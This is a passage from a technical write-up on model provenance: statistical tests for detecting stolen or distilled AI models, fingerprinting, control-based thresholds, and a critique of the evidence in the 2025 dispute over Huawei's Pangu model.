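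5. A statistical test checks whether the average for A is higher than the average for N.

If u(A) and u(N) are the two averages, the null hypothesis is

u(A) ≤ u(N)

The arbitrator concludes that the encoder is stolen if the p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the test can never show that an encoder was not stolen.

In experiments on five image datasets, a test by Dziedzic and colleagues distinguished stolen encoders from independent ones. It still worked when the thief shuffled the entries of each embedding or applied a linear transformation to it, because the test doesn't directly compare the suspect's embeddings with the original's. It gave stronger evidence of theft when the copy was more faithful, so a student that learned only part of its teacher's behaviour would be harder to detect.

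A threshold of 0.05 is lax for a broad search, since it could wrongly flag as many as 30 of 600 independent encoders. The new images also have to match the training images closely, because any systematic difference between A and N could produce a false result. The test also flags encoders trained directly on the owner's data, not just those trained on the owner's outputs. That may suit an owner whose data is private, but much of a language model's training data is public, and its rivals have probably trained on the same pages.

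The owner of a language model could instead test whether a suspect model was trained on the answers the alleged distiller collected. The account records identify the suspicious accounts, and if the owner kept their exchanges, it has the exact text. The owner could have the same version of the teacher generate fresh answers to the same prompts and keep these private. A model trained on the collected answers should assign them slightly higher probability than the fresh ones, while a model that was not trained on them should assign both sets similar probabilities. Because both sets come from the same teacher, a general resemblance to the teacher would not affect the result.

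This proposed method needs token probabilities from the suspect model, which are available for models with open weights but not for many online services. It could fail if the student trained on each answer only once and retained too little of it, or if the distiller paraphrased the answers before training. A positive result would show only that the model had trained on that text, not who had collected it.

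### Signatures planted in advance

An owner can avoid some of these difficulties by planting a signature in the teacher's outputs in advance, as *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* does, and then using a secret key to test suspect models for it.

Chance matches are easier to measure with a key than with a natural fingerprint. The owner can score the suspect model with the real key and with thousands of unused random keys. An unrelated model might share the teacher's training data or writing style, but it should not match the real key better than the random ones.

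Distillers may look for signatures. A September 2026 advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes quality checks that the accused companies use to detect defensive countermeasures. Even a clear match would not prove that the student model's developer used fraudulent accounts, because customers publish AI-written text and the developer might have found it on the web.

### Innocent resemblance and lost traces

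Natural fingerprints have more serious problems, starting with shared training data. *TokenPrint* found more overlap between models trained separately on identical data than between the models in its three pairs of a base model and a heavily retrained derivative. Two labs that collect the same web pages and buy similar human-written examples could produce similar models without any distillation.

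Some of those web pages contain the teacher's own text, because people post chatbots' answers on forums, in code repositories and in public datasets. Any recent model has probably trained on some of these answers. A more popular teacher leaves more text online, so a fingerprint might detect traces of it in almost every new model. The best controls would be models trained on web data of about the same age as the suspect's, although an owner can't be sure that those models weren't deliberately distilled from the teacher too.

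A student may also have several teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that they say extracted text from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Training on a mixture would probably weaken the trace of each teacher. Two students of the same teacher would also resemble each other, even though neither derives from the other. An investigator should therefore compare the suspect with every plausible teacher. If the suspect is about equally close to Claude and GPT, it might have learned from both, from a third model that had learned from both, or from neither.

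Training after distillation can hide a model's connection to its teacher. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* fine-tuned two models on 1,200 maths problems at a time and then asked them ordinary questions. Averaged over several strengths of fine-tuning, a classifier using word and character sequences told the fine-tuned model from its base 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. That is a modest change after very little training. A commercial developer may follow distillation with far more reinforcement learning, which could overwrite many of the teacher's habits.

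The teacher's outputs may make up only a small share of the training data. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training run. They would have more influence than their share suggests if they were used late in training, when a model learns how to answer, but such a small share still makes a faint, patchy trace of the teacher more likely than a wholesale resemblance.

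Testing a model through an online service can produce a misleading match. Anthropic said that some labs secretly rerouted their own users' requests to Claude to collect the answers. An investigator who queried such a service could receive text from Claude and find an almost perfect match. The investigator would learn about the rerouting but nothing about the lab's own model. If the weights are public, the investigator can avoid this problem by running the model independently.

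### Owner-made students as positives

The owner of a protected model could train open base models on its answers and use these students to teach an encoder to recognise distillation, but training them is expensive.

The account records would make these students more realistic, because an owner that has identified a campaign has the distiller's prompts and the teacher's answers and can train students on them. Such students may already exist, since Anthropic refers to its own research on how much distillation from a frontier model improves a student. The owner still wouldn't know which base model the distiller used, how it filtered the transcripts, what other data it added or how it trained the model afterwards.

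If all of a teacher's students started from the same base, the encoder could lower its loss by recognising the base instead of the teacher. A crossed design prevents this by training every base on every teacher's answers to the same prompts. With four teachers and five bases, the owner would train 20 students. Two students with the same teacher but different bases would form a positive pair, giving 40 pairs. The most useful negatives would be the 30 pairs with the same base but different teachers, since these differ only in whose answers the student copied. With only 20 students, a queue would probably add little.

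The three other teachers could be open models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. The teachers should also be similar in general quality. Otherwise the encoder might learn to separate students of a strong teacher from students of weak ones.

The encoder should probably compare each answer with other models' answers to the same prompt. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* tested this by subtracting the average embedding of all the candidate models' answers to a prompt from each answer's embedding. This raised accuracy on the Gemma pair from 72.7% to 88.5%. The researchers treat the method as a diagnostic because it needs every candidate's answer to the same prompt, but an investigator who chooses the prompts can collect those answers.

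It is uncertain whether the encoder would recognise a student made by another recipe. The most encouraging evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, whose encoder trained on five pirated image classifiers and then recognised others with different architectures and training methods. But those copies learned their task from the protected model's answers, and the inputs suited that one model. A language model that gets a fraction of a percent of its training text from the teacher is much harder to recognise. Results on compiled code are less encouraging, since *CEBin* recognised functions less reliably when they were compiled for types of processor missing from its training data.

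An encoder trained on varied students would probably work on students with a new architecture, because its only input is their answers. It seems more likely to fail when the distiller mixes several teachers or adds heavy reinforcement learning, since both change the answers. The owner could check this by leaving one recipe at a time out of the training data and testing on it. For example, they could train the encoder only on students that learned from ordinary answers, then test it on students that learned from reasoning transcripts and went through reinforcement learning afterwards. The test set would also need models with the same bases and later training but a different teacher, to show that the encoder was detecting the teacher and not the recipe.

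## From a similarity score to a finding of derivation

Each of these methods produces a similarity score, which an investigator must then turn into a decision. The score means little by itself because each method has its own scale. Among unrelated language models, the highest score was 0.004 for the centred residual signature and 0.930 for the spectral trace. A score of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence of shared weights under the first method but no evidence under the second.

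Scores from a single method can also mislead. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found that REEF, which compares activations, gave similarities above 0.9 between some layers of the independently developed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. *SELF* reports that REEF's scores depend heavily on the dataset, and that carefully chosen input tokens can make HuRef match the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. An accuser should therefore choose the formula and the inputs before seeing any of the suspect's scores.

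### How control models set a threshold

Control models show how high a score can get without derivation. The simplest rule, which *Training Leaves Traces* uses, is to call a suspect related only if it scores higher against the protected model than every control does.

A counting argument gives this rule's false alarm rate. Suppose the suspect is in fact unrelated and the investigator has n controls. There are then n + 1 unrelated models, each with a score. If only chance separates them, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the suspect comes out on top with a probability of 1/(n + 1), or less if a tie counts as no finding:

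p ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

If the suspect scores higher than all ten controls, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls, and 0.01 takes 99. This p is the probability that an unrelated suspect would score higher than all the controls, not the probability that this suspect is unrelated.

The size of the margin does not affect the bound. CodeLlama scored 0.336 against Llama 2 and the highest-scoring of seven controls scored 0.0004, but seven controls can support only p ≤ 1/8, or 0.125. Even this bound may be too low, because models that share a root do not count as separate controls. The seven include two versions of OpenLLaMA and two of Baichuan, and if each pair counted once, the bound would be 1/6. A margin this wide is informative, but converting it into a smaller p-value requires an assumption about how the scores of unrelated models vary.

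The counting argument assumes that the controls resemble the suspect in every respect except ancestry, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose the protected model and the suspect both write Python code from French instructions, while the controls are general English models. The suspect would probably score higher than all of them because of its subject, whether or not it was derived from the protected model. Nikolić and colleagues recommend using other French coding models as controls in such a case. Differences in architecture, size, tokenizer, training data and chat formatting can all cause the same problem. No real set of controls matches the suspect on everything, so the bound is only approximate.

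Zhang and Goldstein avoid controls by calculating how well unrelated weights would align by chance. Their method, MDIR, starts with the two models' token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. Using the tokens that both vocabularies contain, it finds the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's, then the reordering of dimensions closest to that rotation. A number c measures how close they are, and its maximum is the number of dimensions, d. If the models started from unrelated random weights, the rotation should be random, and

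p ≤ d! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor d! allows for all the reorderings that the method could have chosen.

To test MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer, replaced its token embeddings with zeros and trained it further. The model has 896 dimensions, so the bound stays above 1 until c reaches about 102. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, which is too low to be evidence of derivation. After 12 billion tokens, c was 325.9 and the p-value was 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

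The chance of a mistaken finding is far higher than that figure, because a file may be mislabelled. The formula also leaves out an unknown constant, and the supporting proof treats one model's embeddings as random numbers, which trained embeddings are not. The experiments are more reassuring. Small models with different random starting weights showed no significant match even after training on the same data, and MDIR classified every pair in LeafBench correctly. But MDIR needs both models' weight files, so an investigator who has only the suspect model's answers still depends on controls.

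### Searching a large pool

Testing more suspects produces more chance matches. If each of 1,000 unrelated suspects has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the investigator should expect about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false accusations to at most 5%. Each test then needs p ≤ 0.05/1,000, or 1/20,000, which requires 19,999 controls by the counting argument. Far fewer independently trained models exist. With 99 controls, the investigator could screen at most five suspects at the corrected level.

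A low false alarm rate can also mislead when derived models are rare. Suppose a hosting site has a million models, of which 1,000 derive from the protected one, and a test detects 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag 900 derived models and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be derived.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
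| Derived | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unrelated | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged models that are derived, is 900/10,890, or about 8%. Most published black-box methods would do no better. At a 1% false alarm rate, Zhang and colleagues detected 88% of related pairs in their main test, which would also give about 8% here. Han and colleagues detected 40%, which would give about 4%.

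The same test is much more convincing when the investigator already has a reason for suspicion. The odds of derivation after a positive result are

odds after = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

The ratio here is 90, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a model is a copy by 90. In the million-model pool, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 11. If other evidence already makes a single suspect as likely as not to be a copy, they rise to 90 to 1. Evidence such as ModelBest's unpublished bamboo-slip data can therefore matter as much as the quality of the test.

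Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision in the large pool to 90%, but that rate would be hard to verify. Even if a test raised no false alarms on 300 independent models, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Searching in two stages, as CEBin does for compiled code, is more practical. The 10,890 flagged models would go through a slower comparison. If that comparison kept 99% of the derived models and 0.1% of the others, 891 derived models and about 10 others would remain. This holds only if the two stages' errors are unrelated. A non-derived model that passes one comparison of answers may well pass another, so the second stage should use different evidence, preferably weights.

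### Testing a suspect against many possible parents

Nikolić and colleagues turned first-token agreement into a complete test. They compare each control with the suspect instead of with the protected model, to check whether the suspect resembles its alleged parent more than it resembles other plausible sources.

1. The program measures the suspect's first-token agreement with each candidate parent and each control.
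2. If a control agrees most often, the test ends without a finding.
3. Otherwise, a z-test compares the top candidate's share of matches with that of every other model. The z-test is a standard way to judge whether two proportions differ by more than chance.
4. The Holm–Bonferroni procedure sorts the m resulting p-values, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on. The candidate counts as the parent only if every comparison succeeds.

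The researchers built two benchmarks from over 600 popular models on Hugging Face. Benchmark A has 10 general-purpose pretrained models and their derivatives, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Benchmark B is more varied, with 531 models of under a billion parameters each, 57 of them pretrained. All the pretrained models in each benchmark served as controls.

| Prompts | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
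|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Nikolić and colleagues report that, with 3,000 prompts, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall (the share of derived models whose parent it found) of 80% to 90%. They got similar results with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagree.

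More prompts found more parents but also produced more false findings, which is unusual for a statistical test. Suppose a suspect agrees with an unrelated candidate on 30% of prompts and with the closest control on 27%. With 500 prompts the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.15, and with 3,000 it gives about 0.005. The difference is real but may come from similar training data. The z-test accounts for random variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of controls. By the counting argument, 57 controls cannot support a p-value below 1/58, or about 0.017, however many prompts the investigator sends.

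Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% on benchmark A and below 10% on benchmark B, where four models were unlikely to include a good match for a specialised suspect. Precision was close to 100% when the researchers named one candidate parent in advance, because a false match then had to be with that particular model. This easier case applies to an owner asking about a single protected model. However, 383 of the 531 models in benchmark B were derived from others, so its precision figures would not apply to a pool where derived models are rare.

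This test names at most one parent, although a model can have several ancestors. Testing each candidate separately doesn't solve this, because false alarms accumulate. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% if the errors are independent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, from February 2026, tests all the candidates together and returns a set of likely ancestors.

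The method measures the distance between the suspect's response and each candidate's response to every prompt. It then finds the candidate with the lowest distance relative to the average, allowing for variation between prompts. To test whether this could be chance, it shuffles the distances among the candidates within each prompt, typically 1,000 times, and counts how often a candidate stands out as much. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, the method adds the closest candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

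The researchers tested this on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using about 100,000 prompts. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

The paper proves that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. But the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. The proof therefore shows that the method will find the most similar models, but only assumes that these are the ancestors. The definition also makes all ancestors equally close to the suspect, whereas parents were closer than grandparents in the experiments. Finally, the guarantee does not limit how many unrelated models the set may contain.

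It is also puzzling that the average p-value was above 0.85 when the candidates included no ancestor. Unrelated models differ in how often they agree with a suspect, and 100,000 prompts should make even small differences significant, so the method as described ought to flag the closest one as an ancestor. Anyone planning to rely on the method should check the released code first.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

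A 2025 dispute shows the risk of alleging derivation from a striking score with few controls. On June 30 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. On July 4 a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a larger one, often a mixture of experts, by reusing its weights and training further.

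A transformer layer has four attention matrices: query, key, value and output. For each kind of matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, giving a curve of spread against depth. They then correlated the two models' curves, stretching the shorter one if the models had different numbers of layers. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

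Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on July 5, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that Huawei claimed to have trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, and that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

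The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's released code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice is evidence of copied code, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. It is compatible with Huawei's statement, quoted in Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, that the model "referenced other open-source codes". ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a news report in which a former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, but gives no further detail.

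Yoon and colleagues tested the statistic on known derivatives. The curves barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, and they stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts. These checks show that derived models score high, but the accusation also requires unrelated models to score low, and there was little evidence that they do. The paper gives no threshold and no false alarm rate.

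Besides Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the twelve-model comparison includes ten models that could serve as controls. Ten controls would give a bound of 0.09 at best, but most of these models were Qwen or Llama versions, and some were related to one another. The only independently trained models from other developers in the paper's list are OLMoE and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which would give a bound of 0.25. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so models from one developer can score nearly as high as the disputed pair.

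The missing controls are independently trained models with about the same depth, width and attention design as Pangu, ideally including other mixtures of experts. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 0.927 correlation comes from a shared design and training recipe. The curves have only one value per layer, and any two curves that rise smoothly with depth will be strongly correlated.

Later work supports the statistic in general but does not settle this case. Zhang and Goldstein tested it on LeafBench, where it had an AUROC of 0.995 and detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate. However, Chen, Shang and Liu's spectral trace, which is almost the same measurement when weights average about zero, gave pairs without a shared base scores as high as 0.930. Their fine-tuned models all scored at least 0.997, but they tested nothing as drastic as upcycling followed by trillions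 of tokens of training.

A score of 0.927 was a good reason to investigate Pangu further, but it didn't justify the paper's claims of plagiarism and fabricated documentation. Huawei published the weights, so researchers can apply stronger tests. One such test, MDIR, can compare models with different tokenizers and matched the upcycled Qwen model to its source with overwhelming statistical significance. Zhang and Goldstein nevertheless list Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin".

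### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same score as comparing B with A. Even if a high score passes every check, B may derive from A, A may derive from B, or both may derive from a third model, such as Llama 3 in the Llama3-V dispute. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even when neither developer used the other's model.

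Release dates help show which model came first but can mislead, since a company may have trained a model long before releasing it. Dated checkpoints and training logs are better evidence if the developer could not have fabricated them later. *Training Leaves Traces* also relies on outside records to establish which model was derived from the other.

When the common ancestor C is available, an investigator could subtract its weights from those of A and B to compare what each model changed. If A and B were fine-tuned independently, the two differences should point in mostly unrelated directions. If B instead started from A and moved equally far in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the differences would be about 0.71 (1/√2). B would also lie about 1.4 times as far from C as A does, which would hint that B came later. This is a suggestion, not an established test, and it would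 need controls too, because fine-tuning on similar data could push two models in similar directions.

It is difficult to work out a family tree of models even with full access to their weights. MDIR can show that three models are related, but not which two are closest. Comparing the models' answers gives even weaker evidence, since distillation and shared training data can produce the same resemblance.

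A low score is not proof of innocence either, because a developer may have deliberately disguised the model.

### A fair test of a momentum encoder

A momentum-trained encoder would have to recognise derivation in unfamiliar cases, and do so better than simpler methods. It should therefore be tested on model families absent from its training data. This is hard to arrange because LeafBench, for example, has only seven base models. An encoder that succeeded on all seven families, each held out in turn, could still have a true success rate as low as 65% on new families.

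The benchmark in *Provable Model Provenance Set* has 78 source models, including both Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version. An investigator who treated every source model as a separate family could put closely related models on both sides of the split. The investigator should also count results by family rather than by pair, because 50 fine-tunes of one base model provide much less evidence than 50 base models with one fine-tune each.

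The alterations in the test should also be new to the encoder. The investigator could train the encoder without any merged models, test it on merged models, and then do the same for fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and distillation. Reporting each result separately would show which kinds of derivation the encoder misses.

Every related pair needs unrelated controls with the same architecture. For large models, the seven independent models with Llama 2's design are a rare existing set of such controls. Zhang and Goldstein made a small set by training four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Fine-tuning two independent base models on the same two datasets would give a similar test for derivation. An encoder that detects ancestry should group the four resulting models by base model, while one that detects training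 data would group them by dataset.

The encoder should also compete with training-free methods that have the same access and a similar budget of queries.

| What the encoder reads | Training-free baseline | Data from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | MDIR, centred residual signature | Weight file |
| Activations | REEF | Weight file and a fixed set of inputs |
| First tokens | Agreement with controls | 500 to 3,000 prompts |
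| Free text | *SetPrint* | 200 answers |
| Multiple-choice answers | *Stemma* | 160 answers, plus token scores from the source model |

From model weights, MDIR identified SOLAR-10.7B as the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24. It also matched the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B to particular layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model twice as wide. Changes of depth and width had seemed the most promising cases for a trained encoder, so the encoder would have to outperform MDIR on them or at least search much faster.

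The investigator should train other encoders on the same inputs to test whether momentum contrast itself helps. One encoder could take its negatives from a single large batch, and another could use an ordinary classification loss. Comparisons with an untrained encoder and with a plain distance between the inputs would show whether training helps.

The investigator should set the threshold on one group of unrelated families and measure false alarms on another. Detection at a 1% false alarm rate is more informative than AUROC, but confirming that rate would require testing about 300 independent models without a false alarm. With 57 models, even a perfect result would only show that the rate is below about 5%. Many of the searches should use a pool that contains no true parent, since the encoder will always rank some model first.
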